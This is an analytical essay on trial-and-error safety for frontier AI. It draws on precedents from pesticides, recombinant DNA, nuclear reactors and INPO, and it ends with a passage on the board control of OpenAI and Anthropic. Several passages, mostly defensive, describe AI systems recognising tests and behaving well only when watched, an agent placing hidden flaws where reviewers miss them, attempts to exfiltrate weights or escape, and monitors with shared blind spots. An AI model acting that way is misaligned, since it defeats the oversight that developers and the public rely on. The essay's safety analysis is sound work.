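Paul Christiano, who helped develop the use of human feedback to train language models, accepts that developers may face a critical try, at which failure would be irreversible. But he rejects the claim that they can learn little about alignment before then. He argues that they can experiment on weaker systems, see what fails and improve their methods.

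Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes whether a failure would be irreversible from how likely it is. Sipping from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the drinker could not learn from a fatal poisoning. Taking the sip is still reasonable because the water is very unlikely to be poisoned. An irreversible failure is therefore worrying only if it is also reasonably likely, and people can make it less likely by learning from less serious failures. For instance, they might catch an AI system attempting to take over and study what it did. Carlsmith also points out that people landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after enough work in similar but less dangerous conditions.

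Some researchers think AI development already works by trial and error. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published early in 2026, Jan Leike of Anthropic says that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. His colleague Evan Hubinger describes work on "model organisms", in which researchers deliberately bring out bad behaviour in a model to study it and test remedies. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had left a job in AI safety because he thought current methods would be enough, argues that developers can fail many times and still recover. He does not expect any new model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models need so much capital and improve relatively slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth.

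That argument holds only while those three facts remain true. Leike himself told Transformer that researchers were still working on alignment in "easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would start to break once models were far beyond human ability. Models have become considerably more capable since then, so developers are already applying lessons from weaker systems to stronger ones.

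### Does good behaviour in a test predict good behaviour elsewhere?

Unlike a steel beam, a capable AI system may behave differently when it is being watched. It may behave well in a test because it would behave well anywhere, because it has recognised the test, or because it has no chance of gaining anything by misbehaving. Carlsmith considers this a particularly important worry, since AI systems might actively work against attempts to learn their motives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* noted that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. This makes a clean test result less reassuring, though it does not prove that any model has harmful aims.

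Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, that a dangerous model which does not recognise tests misbehaves in 5% of them, and that a safe model never misbehaves. If the model does not recognise tests and passes 100 independent ones, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 0.07%, because a dangerous model would have had only a 0.6% chance of passing them all.

Now suppose a dangerous model also has a 50% chance of recognising every test and behaving well. After the same 100 clean results, the chance that the model is dangerous is still about 5.3%. Another thousand tests of the same kind would hardly reduce it, because the remaining risk comes almost entirely from dangerous models that pass every time.

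Researchers can improve tests by making them look more like ordinary work, or by examining a model's internal activity as well as its answers. They can also train a model to behave deceptively, as a "model organism", and see whether their tests catch it. But they cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to take over, and a more capable model will be better at recognizing a fake one. Transformer quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thinks problems are particularly likely when systems go from being less powerful than humans to more powerful, because many more actions become possible, including hiding what they do.

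Christiano and Carlsmith are right that people can learn a great deal before an attempt whose failure could be irreversible. Developers have good evidence about failures that weak and strong models share, such as misunderstanding an instruction. They have much weaker evidence about failures that become possible, or worthwhile for the system, only when it is more capable. Even a long record of safe behaviour by systems that could not have done much damage is therefore weak evidence that the first system able to do so will behave safely.

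### Four conditions for learning safely from mistakes

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, studied how the United States regulated hazards such as toxic chemicals, and found that trial and error had worked better than they expected. For example, beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after farmers began using inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s advisers were telling farmers to spray only after their trees had finished blossoming, and orchardists quickly did so.

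Other damage took much longer to discover. By the 1920s, some orchard soils contained up to 600 parts per million of arsenic from pesticides, over forty times the natural amount, and newly planted trees struggled to survive. Farmers had kept spraying because it increased their harvests right away. Persuasive evidence against DDT, a later insecticide, took about 25 years to accumulate.

Morone and Woodhouse identify several things that make trial and error difficult. A trial may affect the whole globe, its consequences may be irreversible, and information about errors may arrive late. There may also be too many hazards to monitor. From these difficulties, and from the dispute about AI, one can derive four conditions under which trial and revision is safe:

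- The trial is small enough that people could bear the worst plausible result.
- Errors show quickly, before the trial grows or other things come to depend on it.
- Somebody has the means, the authority and a reason to correct them.
- The small trial resembles the larger use that will follow it.

A trial's strength in one respect can sometimes make up for a weakness in another. Discovering errors slowly matters less if the trial stays small until the evidence arrives, and an irreversible loss may be acceptable if it is small. But these strengths don't make up for a trial that doesn't resemble the larger step a company wants to take. The company can run a small, closely monitored and fully reversible trial and still learn almost nothing about that step.

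Trial and error works only if people have a reason to correct their errors, which is easy to overlook. A writer for Econlib points out that accurate information achieves nothing if the people who receive it have no incentive to act on it. He also uses American health care to show how repeated small reforms can produce a bad result. Each new policy created problems that led to more policies, until the system was complicated and fragile. An AI company could similarly add a patch after every incident without asking why the incidents keep happening.

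### Widening an AI agent's access

Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to propose changes to its software, and an engineer has to approve each one. This is slow, so the company considers giving the agent more freedom in three stages.

| New permission | Is the trial small? | Do errors show quickly? | Can the company correct them? | Does it resemble the previous stage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a separate copy of the software | Yes | Usually, when the software fails its checks | Yes, by deleting the copy | Yes |
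| Change the live training software without approval | No, because later models depend on it | Crashes do, but subtle flaws may not | It can restore the software, but may have to retrain models | Partly |
| Move model weights between computers | No | Perhaps not before a copy leaves | No, once copies are out of reach | No, because the agent can now help a model escape |

The first stage suits trial and revision because the company can let one team try it for a week and see what goes wrong.

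At the second stage, the company must work out whether it would notice a problem. Suppose the agent makes 500 changes a day and one in 1,000 contains a hidden flaw, so it introduces 15 flaws in 30 days. If engineers examine a random 2% of the changes and recognise half the flaws they see, they have a 1% chance of catching any particular flaw and an 86% chance of catching none all month. Managers who widened the agent's access after a clean month would be relying on almost no evidence. If the engineers examined 20% of the changes, the chance of catching none would fall to about 21%.

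These figures assume that flaws occur at random. An agent trying to deceive the company could put flaws where engineers were least likely to notice them.

The company also needs to keep its old approval process in working order. If it moves the reviewers to other jobs and plans its releases around the agent's speed, withdrawing the permission could stop work for weeks. This is Collingridge's dilemma inside a single company, because the permission becomes harder to withdraw every month even though the company is still allowed to withdraw it.

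At the third stage, good behaviour so far is little evidence of what the agent would do, because it has never before had a chance to send the weights outside the company. A small trial does not help much either, since one leaked copy may be enough to cause irreversible harm. The company could refuse the permission, or it could limit the harm from a failure, for example by installing network controls that stop large files from leaving and that the agent cannot alter. An attempt to send out the weights would then fail and leave a record. The company could learn from this near miss, an event that did little harm but could have done far more.

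The company should grant one permission at a time, for the reason Popper gave. If it expands the agent's access, installs a new model and reduces monitoring in the same week, it will struggle to tell which change caused a problem. It should also repeat the trial when it replaces the model, because the earlier results came from a different system.

### Changing the technology and changing the rules

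After the agent makes a mistake, the company can change the technology by retraining the agent or taking away a permission. It can also change the rule that let managers grant the permission. Getting the rule right usually takes longer, because people have to see the results of many decisions before they can tell whether the rule is bad or one manager was careless.

People can improve a rule by trial and error only if they survive its failures and keep the power to change it. Suppose a rule lets a manager widen an AI agent's access after a month without incidents. If the agent then damages some software, the company can restore the software and require more thorough checks in future. Suppose another rule lets executives publish a model's weights after in-house testing, and the tests miss a dangerous ability. The company can rewrite that rule too, but the new version will protect people only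 from the next model. If the failure left AI systems or a small group in permanent control, nobody else could rewrite the rule.

Companies and governments can start with rough rules for survivable failures and improve them with experience. For irreversible failures, they need to start with strict rules and relax them only on evidence from safer sources, such as experiments, analysis and near misses. A rule that proves too strict does some harm, but they can usually relax it later.

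Wildavsky would reply that people tend to underestimate that loss because, for example, nobody can name the patients a delayed medicine would have saved. Contemporary Thinkers also describes his warning that a government that requires today's safest practice prevents anyone from discovering a safer one. A strict rule should therefore cover only the step that could cause the irreversible failure and leave developers free to experiment with everything else. It should also specify what evidence would justify relaxing it, since a temporary precaution can otherwise easily become permanent.

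Starting with loose rules creates the opposite problem. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) warns that by the time an agency can justify regulating a new industry, the industry may have enough political power to stop it. The article proposes that agencies impose a moratorium on a risky technology while they organise experiments to learn about its dangers and how to reduce them. This would protect the public and give the agency more time to act. The article applies the idea to fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles. A similar moratorium on one dangerous use of AI could help if the experiments resembled that use closely enough to inform the eventual rule.

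Strict rules can themselves cause an irreversible failure. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper thought the basic question of politics was how to stop bad rulers from doing too much damage, and he valued democracy because it lets people remove them without violence. Suppose a government gave one agency sole control over the most capable AI to prevent a race between companies. If the agency became corrupt and could use its AI to defeat every challenger, nobody could reverse the decision. Courts, legislators or voters would need to keep the practical ability to take that control away, including control of the computers that run the AI.

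## How have other hazardous technologies avoided disaster?

In the 1970s, American geneticists started with strict rules and relaxed them when evidence supported doing so. Thousands of their experiments caused no known health problems. People doing other hazardous work have kept good safety records by quite different means, some of which depend on conditions that AI developers lack.

### Air traffic control and aircraft carriers

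In the mid-1980s Todd LaPorte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed likely to have disasters but did not. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they studied flight operations on the US Navy's largest aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. They later called these high-reliability organisations, meaning organisations that run a hazardous technology for long periods with almost no serious failures.

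*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), by LaPorte and Paula Consolini, reports what the group saw. In five years, air traffic controllers handled aircraft 75 million times without a mid-air collision between planes they were tracking and directing by radar. When crews moved aircraft around very crowded carrier decks, two aircraft touched in only about one of every 7,000 moves.

Authority in these organisations changes with the pace of work. In quiet periods, people follow written procedures and senior staff make decisions. When traffic builds up, decisions pass to whoever has the most relevant skill, whatever their rank, and colleagues watch for each other's mistakes. In an emergency, people take up roles they have already rehearsed. According to Roberts, managers monitor the decisions of people closer to the work and step in only when they see something about to go wrong. The carriers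 also use a "buddy system" in which a second crew member observes the first. At the time of the study, they had twenty kinds of communication device so that one failure would not cut anyone off.

LaPorte and Consolini name several conditions that make it possible for an organisation to run a hazardous technology without disaster. Everyone involved agrees on the goals, people understand the technology well, and the organisation has ample resources, for instance to train staff continuously. Rochlin added that such an organisation can't easily trade a little safety for a little more output, and that it avoids learning its main task by trial and error.

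The figures are impressive even after allowing for chance. If the true rate had been one collision in 25 million handlings, controllers would have had only about a 5% chance of getting through 75 million without one. On the carriers, a crew that makes 70,000 moves can expect about ten contacts between aircraft, most of which do limited damage, so it can tell when its work is getting worse long before a disaster.

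It is harder to say what caused these records. Roberts acknowledges that researchers still mostly choose organisations they already think are reliable, so others may have done the same things and failed. The original research group also studied only parts of larger organisations, and only once these were performing well, which had taken many years. In the 1930s, for example, air traffic controllers tracked planes with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights, and had no direct radio link to the pilots.

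Morone and Woodhouse, whose study of American regulation supplied the previous section's pesticide cases, regard air traffic control as an exception because controllers have nearly complete information and only a few things can go wrong. With most new technologies, people know too little at the start to prevent every error, so they need a way to survive the errors they make.

### Five strategies

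Morone and Woodhouse studied toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic research, the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect, and found five strategies in use for avoiding disaster.

The most important strategy is to protect against the hazard itself. A regulator can ban an activity, limit its scale, stop errors from turning into accidents, contain an accident, or reduce the harm once it has spread. Bans are usually impractical and clean-up is usually incomplete, so most protection relies on the measures in between. The second strategy is to err on the side of caution when deciding how strong the protection should be, for example by designing for the worst plausible accident instead of the most likely one.

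Regulators use the remaining strategies to find out whether the protection is right. They test the danger under controlled conditions and learn from experience. They also set priorities, since they cannot investigate everything at once. For example, a US government committee chose a few chemicals a year for testing from the tens of thousands in use.

Together these make a three-step cycle. Regulators start with cautious protection. They then reduce their uncertainty through testing and experience, concentrating on the most serious questions. Finally, they tighten the protection if the danger looks worse than they had feared, or relax it if the danger looks smaller. None of the five cases followed the whole cycle, and Morone and Woodhouse concede that luck and delayed effects explain part of America's good record up to 1988.

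### The case of recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research, which splices genes from one organism into another, is the closest precedent for frontier AI. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg proposed to put DNA from a virus that can cause tumours in animals into a common human gut bacterium. Some colleagues worried that the altered bacterium might infect a laboratory worker and start an epidemic, and Berg cancelled the experiment. In 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences asked scientists to put off the experiments that seemed most hazardous, and they voluntarily did. A conference at Asilomar in California set out safety guidelines in February 1975, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded the research, issued formal ones in June 1976.

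The NIH banned six kinds of experiment, including those that would release altered organisms into the environment, although it could make exceptions. It graded the rest by hazard. The riskiest permitted work needed special laboratories with air locks and equipment to decontaminate the air. In case bacteria escaped, it also needed what the NIH called biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

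Researchers then tested the fears. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion bacteria of the standard laboratory strain, E. coli K-12, and all the bacteria died within days. Over two years, nobody found the strain in stool samples from 64 people who worked with it. To test a worst case, investigators put a virus's DNA into the bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Only one of 13 combinations caused illness, and it did so much less often than the virus alone would have.

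The results had some gaps. For example, strains of E. coli can settle in people taking antibiotics, and critics pointed out that the one infection in mice had followed a route that did not exist before gene splicing. But most scientists in the field found the evidence reassuring, and the NIH relaxed its rules four times between 1978 and 1982. By the spring of 1982 it no longer banned any category of experiment.

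Critics said that scientists had united to protect their own work. In 1977 members of Congress proposed sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none reached a vote in either chamber. The NIH was both funding the experiments and regulating them. Morone and Woodhouse accept that self-interest probably played some part. They doubt that it explains why the scientists agreed, because the Atomic Energy Commission had the same double role in nuclear power and the experts there went on arguing for decades. They think the main difference was that geneticists could check each other's claims by experiment.

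### Reactors that outgrew their containment

Nuclear engineers could not do the same. To test a serious accident fully, they would have had to melt down a large reactor somewhere remote, and one meltdown would show only one of the many courses an accident could take. They could test parts of the problem, such as how a small reactor behaves when it loses its cooling water, but they had to calculate the overall risk.

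The regulators assumed that people would make mistakes in designing, building and running reactors, and tried to make reactors safe despite those mistakes. At first they put most reactors in an Idaho desert. When General Electric's scientists wanted to build one near Schenectady, New York, they proposed enclosing it in a gas-tight steel sphere, and by the late 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission required containment for every reactor. A design had to withstand the "maximum credible accident", the worst accident the commission considered believable. Reactors also had wide safety margins and backup systems, which engineers had developed for submarines because a submarine's reactor can't be far from the crew or enclosed in a large building.

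Nuclear safety relied heavily on containment until reactors became too big for it. The largest reactor operating in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts, but by 1966 companies were ordering reactors about six times as powerful. If the core of one of these melted, it might burn through the floor of the containment building. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission decided to rely mainly on preventing meltdowns.

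The regulators' job became much harder once they stopped trusting containment. Until then, they mainly had to work out the effects of the worst accident. Now they had to foresee every combination of faults that could melt a core, and they could never prove that they had thought of them all. They could always consider one more precaution, and each made reactors more expensive. A 1974 government study estimated that plants due to open in the early 1980s would take 8.5 hours of labour per kilowatt to build, up from 3.5 a decade earlier, partly because of safety changes.

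In March 1979, maintenance workers at Three Mile Island accidentally shut off a water supply. The reactor shut itself down, and a valve opened to relieve the pressure. The valve stuck open, although the instruments showed it as closed. Operators thought the reactor had too much water and turned off the emergency cooling. They took more than two hours to discover the mistake, and about half the core melted.

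The accident followed a sequence that nobody had foreseen, so prevention failed in the way its critics had warned. The containment building held most of the radioactive material, even though regulators no longer counted on it. People living within fifty miles received on average less than 1% of the radiation they get from natural sources in a year.

### Are accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought accidents like this were bound to happen. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some systems are so complex that their parts affect each other in ways operators cannot foresee or even observe. If the system is also tightly coupled, so that one fault quickly causes the next, the operators have no time to work out what is happening. The essay *High reliability organizations* quotes him as saying, "The system caused the accident, not the operators." More safety devices may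 not help, since each adds parts that can interact.

Morone and Woodhouse read the same accident differently, noting that despite a chain of errors by designers, maintenance workers and operators, there were several independent ways to get water back into the core. *High reliability organizations* also cites the engineer Nancy Leveson, who studies the same features as Perrow but is more confident that better design and management can reduce the danger.

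Perrow's argument implies that accidents will eventually happen in such systems, but not how often or how bad they will be, so it is stronger as a warning than as a forecast. A society can live with a rare accident if a containment building limits the damage. But when a failure would be irreversible, the prospect that it will eventually happen is a serious objection, even if it is likely to take a long time.

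In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used the American military's handling of nuclear weapons to test both views, and sided more with Perrow. He found many near misses behind an apparently excellent record. To protect their reputations, organisations had kept these incidents secret or explained them away, and so learned less from them than they should have.

Sagan also argued that backups can create new dangers. In 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed near the early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was a backup that watched the station so commanders would know whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. If one of the weapons had exploded there, commanders could have mistaken the explosion for a Soviet attack.

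Backups can also share a weakness. Suppose an AI developer has two automated monitors, each of which misses 1% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, both miss one dangerous action in 10,000. If half of each monitor's misses come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because both were built from the same model, both miss about one in 200. A third monitor built from that model would barely lower that rate, because it would have the same blind spot.

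Defenders of high-reliability organisations can fairly reply that none of Sagan's incidents led to an accidental nuclear explosion or war, so some of the safeguards must have worked. But people who had narrowly avoided disaster through luck could say the same. Sagan himself described his opponents' belief that a well-designed organisation can make up for the failings of its members as plausible. An organisation can also address his complaint about secrecy by having outsiders inspect its work.

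### Inspection by other companies' engineers

In 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit body that inspects their nuclear plants. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it from the start, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Reactor operators worldwide formed a similar association after the Chernobyl accident, as an INPO executive recounts in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026).

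INPO's inspection teams include working engineers from other companies. In 2006 the industry lent INPO more than 600 of these engineers for short assignments. The teams judge a plant against standards of excellence that often go beyond the law, give it a written report and a numerical rating, and check later whether it has fixed the problems. IBEW, the electrical workers' union, says one Arkansas plant went from a reported 3, near the bottom of the scale, to the top rating of 1 in two years.

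Members also help each other between inspections. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an Exelon engineer who, with his managers' support, spent a week advising a plant owned by Entergy, a competitor.

INPO cannot fine anyone, but its members have followed its recommendations, mainly because they believed a serious accident at one plant could ruin them all. INPO also puts pressure on companies directly. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, with its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company, which would make its plants hard to insure because the industry's insurer reads INPO's reports. In 2007 INPO said it had never needed to suspend a company.

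Safety has also partly paid for itself. An INPO executive says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. In the early 1980s a typical plant had six automatic shutdowns a year and produced 63% of its maximum output. By 2007 most plants had none, and the median plant produced over 91%. These are INPO's own figures, and government regulation continued throughout, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from INPO. But the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, told Camacho that INPO's inspections were far more intrusive than his own agency's.

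INPO keeps its reports confidential, which encourages plants to be frank but prevents the public from checking them. This answers only half of Sagan's objection, since members learn about each other's equipment failures and accidents but outsiders do not see how a particular plant scored, although the regulator can if the plant agrees. Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation, complains that INPO is a monopoly controlled by the big utilities and that it never weighs safety against cost.

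New companies are now testing how far the arrangement depends on shared interests. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. One start-up, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit before it knew how the government would oversee small reactors. TerraPower, however, has joined INPO, according to the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*. The regulator plans to cut its routine inspections of reactors by 40%, according to POWER's *State of the Nuclear Industry 2026*. Its chair has defended plans to inspect less by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture, but a company that stays outside INPO would get less oversight from both the industry and the regulator.

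### What AI developers could copy

| Feature | Where it worked | How well it fits an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert staff take over decisions under pressure | Carriers, air traffic control | Well |
| People agree on the goals | Carriers, air traffic control | Partly; staff want to avoid disaster but disagree about how near it is |
| People understand the technology | Air traffic control | Badly |
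| Small errors are frequent and visible | Carrier decks | Well for crashes, badly for hidden faults |
| Ban, grade, contain, test, then relax | Recombinant DNA | Well for some dangers |
| Containment backs up prevention | Nuclear power | Well, while the containment is stronger than the model |
| Engineers from rival companies inspect | Nuclear power | Partly; the skills exist but the motive is weaker |

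The easiest practices to copy concern how people work together. A developer can let the engineer on duty stop a training run without asking permission, rehearse what to do if a model gets out, and require two people to approve any movement of model weights. None of this requires understanding how the model works internally. These measures cost little compared with a training run, and the leading developers can afford them, although a company in a hurry may be unwilling to spare its best engineers for drills.

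AI developers would find it much harder to copy the controllers' long experience with a familiar technology. To be 95% confident, from its record alone, that fewer than one in a hundred of its releases would cause an irreversible failure, a developer would need about 300 releases without one. Those releases would also have to be similar to each other, but each new model is supposed to be more capable than the last. The geneticists also had the advantage of a familiar technology. They used the same strain of bacterium for years, so the results of a 1977 test were still useful in 1981.

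Even so, the geneticists' approach suits a danger such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer could keep the model inside the company, have experts try to make it give such help, and release it only if they fail. It could also imitate biological containment by leaving the most dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that a stolen copy would be less useful. The approach suits deception less well, because an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently, which E. coli K-12 could not do.

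Caution also required fairly little sacrifice from the geneticists, who gave up a few kinds of experiment for a few years. Morone and Woodhouse found that by 1988 no country had done more than research the greenhouse effect, because cutting emissions would have been expensive and no country could do much alone. An AI developer that holds back its best model may lose revenue and its lead over competitors, so its situation is more like an oil-burning country's than the geneticists'.

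The history of reactors suggests that a developer should recheck its containment whenever it builds a much larger model, because network controls that would hold today's model may not hold one that is better at finding flaws in them. If the developer comes to doubt the controls, it should still keep them while it works on preventing dangerous behaviour. They may contain a failure that nobody predicted, as the containment did at Three Mile Island.

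An INPO for AI could find capable inspectors, since the people who best understand one developer's models often work for another. But an engineer who spent a week inside a rival company might learn how to build a better product, and AI developers compete for the same customers worldwide. They may also fear a rival's accident less than the utilities feared one another's. A disaster could lead to restrictions on all of them, but a smaller failure might send the rival's customers their way. New developers could decline to join, as most of the reactor start-ups have so far, unless insurers or governments gave them a reason to. Such a body would probably do best to start with work that reveals few commercial secrets, such as protecting model weights from theft and sharing reports of near misses.

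## Who inside the company can stop a dangerous decision?

When INPO finds a serious problem at a nuclear plant, it tells the company's chief executive and then the board, because they can shut the plant down. An AI developer's board also has the legal power to halt a training run or a release. But directors meet only from time to time, rely on executives for most of what they know, and may lose their seats if they anger whoever elects them. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a body meant to resist commercial pressure. How much such a body can do depends on which decisions it can stop, what it knows at the time and who can remove it. It also needs the company's staff to accept its decisions. In 2023, OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, and he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

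### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose directors chose their own successors. In 2019 they moved its business into a for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1 billion, but they kept full control. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), quotes the notice telling investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The directors' only obligation was apparently to pursue the nonprofit's mission of safe AI that benefits everyone.

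Four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Microsoft, which then owned 49% of OpenAI's subsidiary, had only a few minutes' notice. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One of them replied that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission.

Microsoft soon announced jobs for Altman and his colleagues. This made the staff's threat to leave much more believable, because they could expect to keep working together with a rich company's support. Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, signed their letter, as did Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors. Many employees also had a financial stake because they held valuable shares, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

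Altman returned to OpenAI, and of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Press reports described Murati and Sutskever as among the more safety-minded researchers, and both later left to found competing companies.

The episode is only weak evidence of what happens when a board tries to stop a dangerous model. The directors dismissed a person and complained publicly about his candour, but did not name a model they wanted to halt. Fried and Reiter think safety worries played some part, but accept that the directors may simply have disliked him. Employees might respond differently if a board delayed one release for two months and told them why.

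### OpenAI since October 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to leave its nonprofit with a large stake in the business but no control over it. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had to approve the change because they oversee the nonprofit. After talks with them, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control, and the attorneys general accepted a revised structure in October 2025.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company but appoints all its directors. Microsoft owns 27%, and employees and other investors own the remaining 47%. Holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the board in a year, but this gives them little control because the Foundation picks the replacements.

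The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model even if the company's own safety rules would allow it. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board. On questions of safety and security, OpenAI's charter requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. It also protects them from liability for doing so, which gives a director who wants to stop a release firm legal support.

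The Foundation's directors are less independent than these rules suggest. All but one of them also sit on the company's board, and Altman sits on both. If they approve a release as company directors, they are unlikely to block it as Foundation directors. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", and the overlap does keep the Foundation's directors informed about what the company is doing.

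It is also unclear how early the committee can step in. It reviews safety in development and deployment, and it can require safeguards or veto company actions relating to safety and security. Fried and Reiter think the veto could reach a wide range of decisions, possibly including a training run or the company's internal use of a model. But the terms they quote do not explicitly mention stopping either, and the committee's powers are not all public. If it cannot stop them, it may act too late to prevent theft of the weights or the model's escape.

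The attorneys general can apparently intervene if the Foundation appoints directors who work against the mission, or fails to remove them. They also required that most of the company's directors be independent of its management. This oversight gives the public some protection from a Foundation whose directors choose their own successors, but Fried and Reiter doubt that the states have the will, means or political strength to use it well. Fortune (2026) reports a suggestion that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to change the terms if its structure makes it hard to go public at a good price.

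### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before going public. The seven co-founders control another special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Neither share pays its holder anything. The arrangement took effect when the company listed in November, and the trust now elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

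A majority of the founders decides how to vote the special share, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports, so four of the seven can choose the remaining three directors. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through ordinary shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together the founders have about 61% of the general vote, so public shareholders cannot outvote them.

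The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the trustees learn that Anthropic is about to release a model they consider dangerous, they can ask the four directors they elected to stop the release. If those directors refuse, the trustees can replace them, and the new directors can vote to halt the release or dismiss Amodei. But finding and briefing willing replacements might take longer than the time left before the release.

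Anthropic has to give the trust advance notice of certain steps. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), these include handing a sufficiently capable model to somebody else and transferring a majority of the shares. Fried and Reiter report that the notice period for some major transactions is five days. A right to be told about a large training run or a new internal use of a model would do more to help trustees prevent an irreversible failure.

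The trust has not always used its power. One of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and in early October his seat was still empty. That left three directors elected by the trust and three by shareholders. Because the chief executive, Amodei, normally breaks ties, the trust could not count on outvoting him until it filled the seat. Outsiders also disagreed about which directors the trust had chosen. In April, Fried and Reiter listed Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, as one of the trust's appointees. In October, loops thought shareholders had elected her.

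By October, Anthropic had also dropped a charter rule that limited the power of the trust's directors. The rule required certain decisions to be approved by either 61% of the directors or one particular director chosen by investors. Four of seven directors is only 57%, so the trust's appointees could not take those decisions alone.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, who heads the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Anthropic put Daniela Amodei on its nominations committee by using an exemption from the Nasdaq stock exchange's rules, which would otherwise require independent directors.

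Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company designed the trust to keep trustees free of any financial interest in Anthropic. The directors they appoint can have such an interest, and Reed Hastings, the lead independent director, holds 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the flotation price. A charitable fund he set up considered buying up to $300 million more in shares, although he would not profit personally from that investment.

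The trustees' limited knowledge of AI may be a greater problem than money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi describes the trust as good at governance but not an AI safety body. The first five trustees included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but by January 2026 only Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health, remained. He and two newer trustees would have to judge a technical danger while some of the world's leading AI researchers assured them it was under control.

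### Who can overrule the trust?

When Altman was fighting for his job, Anthropic's investors and customers asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen there. He told TIME that it could not. One protection for investors was that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the terms of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, according to lawyers who advised on the trust (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The required majority would rise over time, as the company's technology became more powerful.

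Critics thought this might leave the trust with very little power. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The company had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not check how large the majority had to be. The agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, according to loops, who found no way in the charter itself for shareholders to overrule the trust.

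Since then, power seems to have shifted towards insiders. According to thezvi's reading of the securities filing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote with special shares that they receive mainly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Those who have pledged stock have less to gain from a risky release, but they may also be loyal to the founders, as OpenAI's staff were to Altman.

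The founders have practical power too. Besides the chief executive and president, they include the heads of computing, science and model architecture. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei and the other six founders left with him, the directors would face a worse version of the problem OpenAI's board faced in November 2023.

The founders' share will lapse once enough of them have left. The directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. This makes a hostile takeover harder but also slows shareholders who want to replace a bad board.

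### Companies without a trust or foundation

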